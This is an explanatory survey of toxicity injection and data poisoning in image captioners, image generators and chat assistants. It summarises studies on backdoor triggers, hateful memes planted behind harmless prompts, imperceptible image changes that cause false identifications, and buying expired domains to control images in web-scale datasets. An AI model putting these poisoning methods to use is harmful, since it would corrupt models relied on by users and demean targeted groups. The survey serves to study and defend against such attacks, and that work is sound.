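Suppose a captioner writes two captions for each of two pictures. The first picture scores 0.9, and its captions score 0.8 and 0.1. The second picture scores 0.6, and its captions score 0.3 and 0.1. Only the first picture has a caption above 0.5, so TP is 50%. At thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the share of pictures above the threshold minus the share of captions above it is 1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.25 and 0.5 − 0.25. These differences average 0.5, so WInToRe is also 50%. If the first picture's other caption also scored 0.8, TP would stay at 50% but WInToRe would fall to 25%.

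With many evenly spaced thresholds, WInToRe is close to the average input score minus the average output score. A single WInToRe value is hard to interpret because different classifiers score the pictures and the text, and a 0.7 from one needn't mean the same as a 0.7 from the other. Comparing values on the same inputs is more useful, since any difference must then come from the outputs.

### Toxicity before any injection

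Before adding toxic data, Wang and colleagues showed the 21,559 toxic images to eight captioners and generated ten captions for each image. The middle columns of the table break TP down by type of image:

| Captioner | TP, all images | Pornographic | Violent | Bloody | WInToRe, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 89.0% |
| VinVL | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0.02% | 1.7% | 89.6% |
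| OFA | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 90.2% |
| GIT | 11.6% | 26.7% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 86.1% |
| GRIT | 12.8% | 20.8% | 7.0% | 12.2% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA | 29.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 80.9% |
| BLIP | 32.5% | 77.9% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 75.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 40.4% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 64.8% |

The three least toxic models learned captioning from small, clean datasets such as COCO, while most of the others used far more web data. Wang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the gap. The large pretrained language models inside some of the captioners may also contribute. CLIP-ViL has the lowest TP even though it uses CLIP's image encoder, so an encoder trained on web captions isn't enough to make a captioner toxic.

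About 94% of the images that BLIP-2 gave a toxic caption were pornographic. Many of those captions may have been accurate. The dataset's reference captions for such pictures use words like "naked", and Perspective API can rate a plain description of a sex scene as toxic. A model trained only on COCO may do well on this test because it lacks the words to describe these pictures. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often BLIP-2 would insult someone in an ordinary photograph.

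To test image generators, the researchers used 21,805 toxic captions as prompts and made ten pictures from each. TP ranged from 8.1% for CogView2 to 23.3% for Stable Diffusion. They also tried 902 prompts that contained no toxic language but had produced toxic pictures in Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's TP on these prompts was therefore 100%, but CogView2 also produced toxic pictures for 45% of them. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss such cases.

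### Fine-tuning on toxic pairs

For the injection experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three captioners (GIT, GRIT and CLIP-ViL) and three image generators (Stable Diffusion, LAFITE and CLIP-GEN). They trained each model on 100,000 pairs, of which 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% were toxic. The clean pairs came from COCO.

GIT and Stable Diffusion were the most toxic models in their groups, but further toxic data changed them less than it changed GRIT, CLIP-ViL and LAFITE. Training with 5% mono-toxic pairs still raised the TP of GIT's large version from 12.6% to 20.9% and lowered its WInToRe from 86.9% to 82.5%. GIT was most toxic at 5%, and raising the share to 10% didn't make it worse. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, saw a more erratic pattern when they tied toxic replies to one dialect of English.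 One of their models scored 16.6 on toxicity for that dialect with 0.33% poisoned data, but only 2.4 with 1.31%.

Co-toxic pairs had a clearly larger effect than mono-toxic ones. Wang and colleagues think co-toxic pairs help a model connect toxic content in images and text. With 5% co-toxic pairs, Stable Diffusion's WInToRe fell from 80.1% to 77.9%.

That fall means fine-tuning on 5,000 co-toxic pairs raised the average toxicity score of Stable Diffusion's pictures by about 2.2 points out of 100. This is a small change on the full scale, but it is larger than the gap between the least and most toxic of the benchmark's six image generators, which all scored between 79.3% and 81.4% before injection. The overall score averages the results for pornographic, violent and bloody pictures, so if only one type became more common, its own score could have changed by more than six points.

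Wang and colleagues compared the injected models with the originals, not with control copies fine-tuned only on clean pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the toxic pairs from that of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning changed GIT a great deal. With only 1% toxic pairs, its score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference captions, rose from 35.0 to 44.4. A captioner that describes pictures more fully may also mention nudity more often. But clean captions may also make a model less toxic, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of the toxic pairs. A version of BLIP-2 further trained on COCO had a TP of 37.6%, slightly below the ordinary version's 40.4%.

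The doses were also very large by the standards of web data. The hate-speech detector in Birhane and colleagues' audit flagged about 0.3% of LAION-400M's captions, and even the lowest dose, 1%, is more than three times that. Fine-tuning also means the model learns from the toxic pairs last, whereas in pretraining, the long first stage, they would be scattered among hundreds of millions of others. Because every run used 100,000 pairs, the experiment can't show whether the number of toxic pairs or their share matters more. A 5% dose is 5,000 pairs in this experiment but would be more than 20 million in LAION-400M.

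All the captioning tests used toxic images, so they also leave open whether an injected captioner would write abusive captions for ordinary photographs of people. An attacker who pairs toxic text with harmless pictures would presumably want this outcome. A simple test would be to give the original and injected captioners the same ordinary photographs and count the insults in their captions.

### Removing the toxicity again

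Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage. Their method, SMIB, adds a small network after the captioner's image encoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The network converts the encoder's output into a new representation z, from which the captioner writes its text. Training adjusts the network to increase

$$\mathrm{SMI}(y,z)-\beta\,\mathrm{SMI}(z,a)$$

where y is the desired caption and a is a label for whether the pair is toxic. SMI, or squared-loss mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping what the caption needs, and the second penalises keeping anything that reveals toxicity. The weight β was 0.01, and training used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 clean pairs.

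| Captioner | TP before | TP after | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIT, large | 12.6% | 2.9% | 27.5 | 18.7 |
| GIT, large, after 5% injection | 20.9% | 6.5% | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| BLIP, large | 34.6% | 5.2% | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| GRIT | 12.8% | 9.4% | 21.2 | 22.1 |

After treatment with the method, the injected GIT's TP was about half the original model's, but still more than twice that of a treated GIT without injection. The method was much more effective than blocking a list of offensive words, which only reduced BLIP's TP to 26.7%.

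The large falls in CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits its picture, suggest that GIT and BLIP often avoided toxic words by describing something else. For a picture of a naked woman in bed with a man, the treated BLIP wrote "A man is standing next to another man." Two people who compared 50 captions from each model before and after treatment found little difference in quality for GIT and BLIP, perhaps because they paid more attention to fluency than to accuracy.

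A variant for Stable Diffusion adjusted the part of the model that forms the picture, but it was less effective. Of the 1,943 prompts that had produced toxic pictures, 1,469 still did.

### Text-only chatbots

Unlike the captioning experiment, studies of chatbots have separated harmless inputs from toxic ones. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that keep learning from conversations with their users. Microsoft's Tay was one such chatbot, and the company removed it from Twitter after users taught it to be abusive.

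The researchers used other chatbots to play both ordinary and malicious users. Their targets were DD-BART, which they built from a small language model, and BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot whose developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. They then counted how often each one gave a toxic reply. The table shows the highest rate from three methods of attack:

| Conversations with toxic messages | DD-BART, harmless input | DD-BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
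|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

A small dose mainly affected how the chatbots answered abusive users. At a 1% dose, a polite user would have received a toxic reply to at most two in a thousand messages. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the classifier that judged the replies missed about a third of toxic comments in testing.

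In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper difference between harmless and toxic inputs. They fine-tuned three chatbots on data in which 30% of the exchanges were offensive. The chatbots then gave almost no toxic replies to harmless inputs, but with toxic inputs, the rate of toxic replies rose from 8.8% to 50.8% for LLaMA-2-Chat and from 4.6% to 14.2% for BlenderBot.

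The two studies may have found different results for harmless inputs because they paired inputs with replies differently. In the 2023 attack, malicious users often answered a harmless message with a toxic one, which resembles a toxic caption on an ordinary picture. In the later study, many of the offensive exchanges began with something toxic, which is more like a co-toxic pair. If captioners learn in the same way, co-toxic pairs would mostly change how they describe toxic pictures, and it would take many mono-toxic pairs to make them write abusive captions for ordinary ones.

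Removing the toxic examples before training partly helped in both studies. In the first, a filter cut DD-BART's rate on toxic inputs from 60.5% to 5.9%, but the rate rose to 36.7% when the attackers adapted to the filter. In the second, the best filter reduced LLaMA-2-Chat's rate only to 28.2%. Cheruvu and colleagues got better results by replacing the toxic replies with polite ones and then training the model to prefer the polite versions. This brought the rate below that of an uninjected chatbot in nearly every setting.

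### Safety training before and after the toxic data

Safety training gives limited protection against toxic data added later. LLaMA-2-Chat had already gone through safety training when Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and it still became toxic. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that several of OpenAI's GPT models also learned harmful behaviour from fine-tuning data, only a small share of which was poisoned. OpenAI's moderation system caught the poisoned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them.

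Toxic web captions usually arrive earlier, in pretraining, and here the evidence is more encouraging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small language models on a cleaned web dataset and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. They then applied two common kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' replies to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, on a scale from 0 to 100:

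| Training after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The toxic data made the model more toxic before DPO, but after DPO it was less than half as toxic as the model trained on clean data. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it more precisely. In support of this, simple classifiers using the models' internal activations recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 4chan data.

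The models had only about a billion parameters, and those trained on 4chan data were also trained on more text overall. The result also may not apply to an attack with image-text pairs. Posts from 4chan are recognisably toxic, but an attacker could pair abusive captions with harmless pictures. A captioner would then have to unlearn the association between the pictures and the abuse, as well as the abusive language itself.

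Other studies found that later training removes some effects of early data and leaves others. Further training on chosen text made the models in *RealToxicityPrompts* less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but a prompt could still make them produce it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text to plant several behaviours. Most of these attacks still worked after safety training, but one meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not.

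No published study seems to have injected toxic pairs into a vision-language model and then given it safety training. Tests of ordinary assistants suggest that safety training on text alone might not be enough to prevent toxic output. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025) reused 5,600 of ToViLaG's pornographic images and found that nearly all the newer models it tested handled harmful written requests safely but produced toxic content when asked to describe toxic pictures. Some of that content may have been accurate description, as in the original benchmark. *MultiTrust* (2024) avoids part of this problem by asking assistants to continue a toxic text, with or without a picture. Many refused when they saw only the text. Adding pictures made the open models more toxic, while GPT-4 with vision refused 26% of the requests without pictures and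 more than 90% with them, even though the pictures were unrelated to the text.

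## Can an attacker attach a harmful meaning to a chosen image or word?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on general toxicity, toxic pairs made up at least 1% of the fine-tuning data. An attacker who targets one image, word or group may need far less. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) planted false labels in CLIP models with as few as three image-text pairs in three million. Later attacks made image generators draw hateful memes when asked for a cat, and made chat assistants mistake one politician for another. But most of these experiments planted harmless labels, and some gave the attacker far more control than someone posting captions on the web would have.

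### Why a narrow target needs few examples

Suppose a dataset has N clean pairs, a share c of which concern the attacker's target, and the attacker adds k pairs. The attacker's share of everything the model sees about the target is

$$s=\frac{k}{k+cN}$$

If the target is a single photograph that appears nowhere else in the dataset, c is 0 and s is 100%, however large the dataset. The same is true of a made-up word or an unusual mark on a picture. A common subject is much harder to link to a harmful meaning. Suppose a group appears in ten million photographs and one in 10,000 of their captions contains an insult. An attacker would need to add about 19,000 pairs containing the insult to raise that rate to one in 500, as in the earlier imaginary example.

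The formula for pointwise mutual information gives a rough estimate of how strongly a single photograph could become linked to an insult. If the insult appears in one in 10,000 captions overall but in every caption for that photograph, it is 10,000 times over-represented there. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, and dividing by a scale factor of 100 gives an advantage of about 0.09 in cosine similarity, compared with only 0.03 in the earlier example. Real models only approximate the optimum this formula describes and tend to learn rare things poorly, so a handful of image-caption pairs may not produce an advantage this large.

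A model can also learn something false about one photograph without changing much else. To become more toxic in general, it has to respond differently to thousands of inputs, while training on clean pairs reinforces its usual responses to most of them. A large neural network can store one photograph as an exception, because moving that photograph's embedding barely affects the loss on other pairs. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy in any of the models they attacked, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

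### Mislabelled photographs in CLIP models

Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker who can add a few image-caption pairs to a scraped dataset but cannot control how developers train or use the model. Their simplest attack pairs a real photograph with false captions. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web images, and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, the photo collection that Shtedritski and colleagues searched for red circles. For each test, they randomly picked a photograph and one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then added pairs combining the photograph with captions about that category.

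With three such pairs in Conceptual Captions, the trained model gave the photograph the false label 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. In the larger dataset, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 pairs. An earlier attack on models that learn from partly labelled data required control of 0.1% of the examples, 1,000 times the rate used here.

The planted captions have to vary. Training on a mismatched pair can bring its two embeddings together by moving the image embedding, the text embedding or both. The attacker wants the image embedding to move, because users will later compare the image with their own labels. If the photograph always came with the same sentence, the model could move that sentence's embedding instead. The embeddings of several different captions about basketball are harder to move, because they would all have to shift and the captions' words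 also occur in clean captions for real pictures of basketball. Moving the photograph's embedding brings it closer to all the planted captions at once. An attacker who can replace only the images on a website, as in a later simulation on LAION-400M, has to use the captions already there.

This attack affects only the chosen photograph. To affect other pictures as well, Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Their trigger was a patch covering less than 1% of the picture. The backdoor worked 50% of the time when they poisoned 0.01% of the training examples, which is 300 pairs in Conceptual Captions.

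The patch made unrelated pictures look alike to the model. Two random photographs typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but with the patch on both it rose to 0.78. The researchers used this rise to compare models, expressing it in standard deviations of the ordinary similarities:

$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity with patch}-\text{mean similarity without patch}}{\text{standard deviation without patch}}$$

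In this case z was about 5. Models with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. Only some models with five million parameters learned it, with z at 5.4 in one case and 0.3 in another. With 30 million parameters, z was always between 5.1 and 5.9. This fits the idea that a model needs spare capacity to store an exception. Widely used CLIP models are many times larger than any of these.

A planted label could also spread to systems that reuse only the image encoder. When Carlini and Terzis trained a new classifier on a poisoned encoder's embeddings, the new classifier mislabelled the chosen photograph whenever zero-shot classification did. The patch was less reliable, sometimes causing errors in zero-shot classification but not in the new classifier. Carlini and Terzis could not explain why.

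All of the planted labels were ordinary ImageNet categories. The contrastive loss treats an insult like any other text, so an attacker could probably plant one in the same way, but this is an inference. A rare slur may be harder to plant than a common word like "basketball". CLIP models are trained on many pictures of basketballs, so the attacker only has to move one photograph's embedding close to theirs, while a rare slur may have no such well-defined place among the embeddings. The effect would also depend on how the model is used. A company that sorts photographs with CLIP is unlikely to include slurs among its labels, so a planted slur would probably not come up. An image search has no fixed list of labels, so anyone who typed the slur might see the chosen photograph in the results.

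The first attack changed the label of one photograph, which need not affect other photographs of the same person. The second worked only on pictures with the patch added. Neither attached a label to a person or a social group. To attach an insult to a whole group, an attacker would have to compete with all the clean captions for that group's pictures.

An attacker can also target a word. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that poisoning could change the text encoder, though they concentrated on images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tests backdoors triggered by words or sentences, as well as attacks on single images. The "toxic" in its title seems to mean poisoned, not abusive. In the single-image attacks on models trained on YFCC data, success levelled off at 35 planted pairs per image.

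### Hateful pictures from harmless prompts

Attackers can target image generators by planting harmful images with innocent captions in the training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on variants of a hateful meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". They did this for four memes, including the antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant and the cartoon Pepe the Frog. Afterwards, a request for a photo of a cat produced pictures that resembled the meme. The attack worked with twenty images for every meme, and with only five for some.

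These numbers are not comparable with three pairs in three million. In the basic version of the attack, the planted examples were the entire fine-tuning set, and in the main experiments the model went through them 40 times. The attacker has to control the whole fine-tuning run. A dishonest contractor or someone who uploads a modified model to a sharing site would have that control, but someone who only posts pictures on the web would not.

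Wu and colleagues measured success by the cosine similarity between BLIP image embeddings of the generated pictures and of the meme. With five training images, the average similarity was 77% for the Happy Merchant and 53% for Pepe the Frog. The unmodified model's pictures of cats and trucks averaged 60% similarity with each other, so 53% is weak evidence of a resemblance, while 77% is much stronger. No human judges took part, so the study can't show how people from the groups that the memes attack would see the pictures.

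After the researchers poisoned "cat", requests for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks also produced meme-like pictures. This spill-over was stronger for subjects whose pictures the model treated as more similar to pictures of cats. With 20 Happy Merchant images, the model's Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 40 to 92.

This partly contradicts the idea that a model can absorb planted examples without changing elsewhere. It probably happened because the fine-tuning set contained no clean pairs to stop the model's output for related subjects from changing. Spill-over is a problem for the attacker because the owner of an image service may notice it and stop using the model. Wu and colleagues developed a less conspicuous version of the attack, which removed about 82% of the rise in the distance for the Happy Merchant,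 but they acknowledge that some side effects may remain.

The researchers tested only prompts with a single subject, such as "a photo of a cat", although real prompts often combine several. To limit misuse, they did not test prompts connected with the group that a meme attacks. The attack also worked for sexual images. After similar fine-tuning, the cat prompt produced pictures of naked women.

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), the planted effect is harder to see. The trigger is two ordinary words in the same prompt, such as "doctor" and "reading", and the effect is a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as the doctor's skin colour. The attacker adds 400 poisoned image-caption pairs to the training or fine-tuning data. The captions describe the images but omit the planted detail, so the bias appears only in the images and a person reading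 the captions would find nothing wrong.

The table shows how often the detail appeared when a prompt contained both trigger words, based on 6,000 images for each model:

| Trigger words | Planted detail | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |
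| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |

Naseh and colleagues summarise the effect as a four- to eightfold increase, which fits every case except the last. The unpoisoned model already drew an old person 44% of the time for the Chinese prompts, so even a perfect attack could have multiplied that rate by at most 2.3. A vision-language model checked the images for the details, and its judgements matched people's for 98% of images when tested on skin colour and 90% when tested on the top hat.

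The pictures generated after poisoning matched their prompts about as well as before, according to CLIPScore. But some of the bias also appeared when a prompt contained only one of the two words "doctor" and "reading". In those cases, the average share of dark-skinned doctors rose from 13% to 33%, even though the researchers had included clean examples for each word on its own.

A picture of a dark-skinned doctor is not degrading, and Naseh and colleagues point out that the same technique could make a generator's pictures of professions more representative. Their results show that an attacker can control how a model depicts a group. An attacker could probably add demeaning details too, although this is an inference, based partly on the openly hateful images that Wu and colleagues planted.

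The researchers estimate that making the 400 poisoned pairs with commercial AI services costs between $12.80 and $17.80. This doesn't include fine-tuning a model or getting the pairs into someone else's data. They list web scraping, malicious insiders and malicious companies as possible routes, but they tested only fine-tuning. In their largest test, the poisoned pairs made up 0.2% of 200,000 examples, and the model still produced the planted details much more often than an unpoisoned model did.

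### False descriptions from chat assistants

Developers usually fine-tune a chat assistant on far fewer examples than they use in pretraining, so a small number of planted pairs can make up a noticeable share of the data. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) added planted pairs to 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture. Their attacker can contribute pairs but cannot control the training. With 30 planted pairs, more than 60% of attacks succeeded. With 50, or 1.4% of the data, the assistant identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in over 95% of test photographs, and mistook a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light in over 80%.

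The test photographs were new to the model, so the false label applied to pictures of Trump in general. Carlini and Terzis, by contrast, had changed the label of one photograph. The model also gave the false label when the question was reworded.

The planted pairs all looked normal to a human reader. For example, a picture of Biden came with a text about Biden, but the attackers had altered the picture imperceptibly so that the image encoder represented it much like a picture of Trump. During fine-tuning, the language model learned to connect that representation with Biden's name. A search for toxic captions would find nothing, because the harm comes from the hidden mismatch between image and text. The attack generally still worked, though less well, when the attackers prepared the pictures with a different model than the one they attacked.

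Xu and colleagues also planted longer false accounts, in which the assistant describes junk food as nutritious or video games as good for physical health. This comes closer to attaching a meaning than planting a wrong name does, because the assistant argues for the falsehood in its own words. Human judges found the answers coherent, though answers about junk food fitted the pictures slightly less well than before. The video game results are harder to interpret, because a model fine-tuned only on clean data already described the games as healthy for about half of the test pictures. Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed in any of the tasks. None of the tasks involved an insult or a stereotype about a group.

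After fine-tuning, developers often apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made the models trained on 4chan text less toxic. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, showed that an attacker can poison this stage as well. Each DPO example has an image I, a question x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}\right]\right)$$

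where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave to it, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the model comes to favour the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the starting model did.

The probabilities depend on the image as well as the words. In a poisoned example, the picture shows Biden, the preferred answer correctly names Biden, and the rejected answer names Trump. The attacker changes only the pixels, imperceptibly, so that training on this correct preference also pushes the model towards the wrong answer for pictures of Trump. To do this, the attacker needs to contribute preference pairs to the developer's data and have a copy of the model from before DPO, which anyone can download if the model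 is open.

The table compares this attack with several alternatives on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. It shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer for new, unaltered pictures, with the poisoning rate in brackets:

| Change to the preference data | Trump named as Biden (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red traffic light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden image changes by Jian and Yang | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
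| Openly reversed preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Image changes similar to those in *Shadowcast* | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Random image changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The hidden changes were about as effective as reversing the preferences on pictures of the target. Their main advantage is that they are harder to spot, since a careful reviewer could notice reversed preferences. Changes like those in *Shadowcast* did poorly here, but Xu and colleagues designed those for ordinary fine-tuning, so this doesn't undermine the earlier result. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters was easier to fool about cars than the small one, but harder to fool about traffic lights. The attack on cars succeeded 86% of the time against the larger version at the same 5% rate.

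The poisoned models still answered correctly for most pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little. A developer who checked only overall performance would probably miss the attack. The main tasks covered identities and colours, so they don't show whether preference training would teach a model a slur as easily, or whether other preference data that penalise abusive answers would cancel the planted association.

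### A fixed number or a fixed percentage?

Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset the size of LAION-2B-en would take 232,000 pairs. The attack would be far easier if 300 pairs were enough at any dataset size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number needed depends on dataset size in language models. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

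The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200.

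A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, followed the same pattern, as did backdoors added during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

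Some evidence suggests that the number of poisoned pairs, and not only their share of the dataset, matters for image-text data too. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis's patch worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and three million pairs. *ToxicTextCLIP* held the poisoning rate constant and varied the size of the dataset. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off, whereas it should not have changed if only the rate mattered.

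Other results fit less well. When Carlini and Terzis used 75 poisoned pairs instead of 300, the backdoor held up in datasets of up to about a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. If the backdoor fails whenever poisoned pairs make up much less than 0.01% of the dataset, 300 would start to fail only in datasets of more than three million pairs, the largest size tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 300 would be enough in LAION-2B-en, which is more than 700 times that size.

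The single-photograph results are also puzzling, because 15 pairs in 15 million succeeded half as often as three pairs in three million. The proportion is the same in both cases, so success should be equally likely if it depends on the percentage of pairs, and more likely with 15 pairs if it depends on their number. The two datasets contain different kinds of captions, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, because the researchers trained only 32 models to measure these success rates.

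A document and an image-text pair also give a model different amounts to learn from. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and each included hundreds of tokens of gibberish. The model learned from predicting each token. A CLIP model only matches a whole caption to a whole image, so 250 pairs may teach it less than 250 documents teach a language model. CLIP models do see each pair many times, but a model that trains on 32 billion examples from LAION-2B-en goes through the dataset only about 14 times, compared with 30 in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.

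The choice of target probably matters most. The gibberish backdoor used a trigger phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding clean text added almost no competing examples. In the formula at the start of this section, c was close to zero. For a target that appears in clean data, c is larger and the attacker's share shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose one caption in 100,000 mentions a certain public figure. Conceptual Captions would then have about 30 such captions, and LAION-2B-en would have about 23,000. To supply half of the captions that mention that person, the attacker would need to add the same number of pairs to each dataset as it already contains.

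An attack may succeed with much less than half, but the number of poisoned examples it needs should still grow with the dataset. The fixed-number result is therefore most likely to apply to a single unpublished photograph, an invented word or an artificial mark, and least likely to apply to a large social group. Even everyday subjects can make up a small share of the training data, however. Naseh and colleagues describe an earlier attack on image generators, Nightshade, that exploits this sparsity for subjects including dogs.

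These experiments don't show whether harmful meanings follow the same rule as gibberish. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the language-model study as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex and harmful behaviours. The company also argues that getting data they control into the training set has always been a bigger obstacle for attackers than the exact number of poisoned examples.

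## Can an attacker get poisoned pairs into a training set?

In most experiments on planted associations, the researchers put the poisoned pairs into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them into a dataset that someone else builds. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed one way to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, revised for publication in 2024), where they calculated that $60 would have bought control of the images in 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pairs. The buyer could not have changed the captions, which is a serious limit for an attack that depends on toxic text.

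### Expired web addresses

The captions in LAION's index stay fixed, but the images remain on their original sites, and whoever controls a site can change its pictures at any time. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this, because the dataset's builders and its later users see different pictures at the same address.

Website owners rent their domain names and have to keep renewing them. When an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and decide what every old address on the site returns. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets, found the expired ones and checked which were for sale. The table shows some of their results:

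| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
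| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The $60 figure is the yearly cost of controlling the cheapest 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M at July 2023 prices, which is about 0.15 cents per pair for LAION-400M.

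Taking over a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To estimate how many people do, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of images. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and few other files. By this strict rule, people downloaded the ten datasets more than 800 times in six months. Companies that made their own copies early would have escaped the attack. Someone who downloads LAION-400M today probably encounters more expired domains than someone who downloaded it in 2022.

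### An attacker who can't write captions

To link a picture with the word "apple", this attacker has to put the picture at web addresses whose captions already mention apples. The index already contains the varied captions that Carlini and Terzis had to supply for their attack.

Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet categories and one unrelated picture for each. For each category, they took 1,000 images whose captions named it (0.00025% of the dataset) and replaced them with the unrelated picture. They then trained a CLIP model on the altered data, and it labeled six of the ten pictures as the category they had been paired with.

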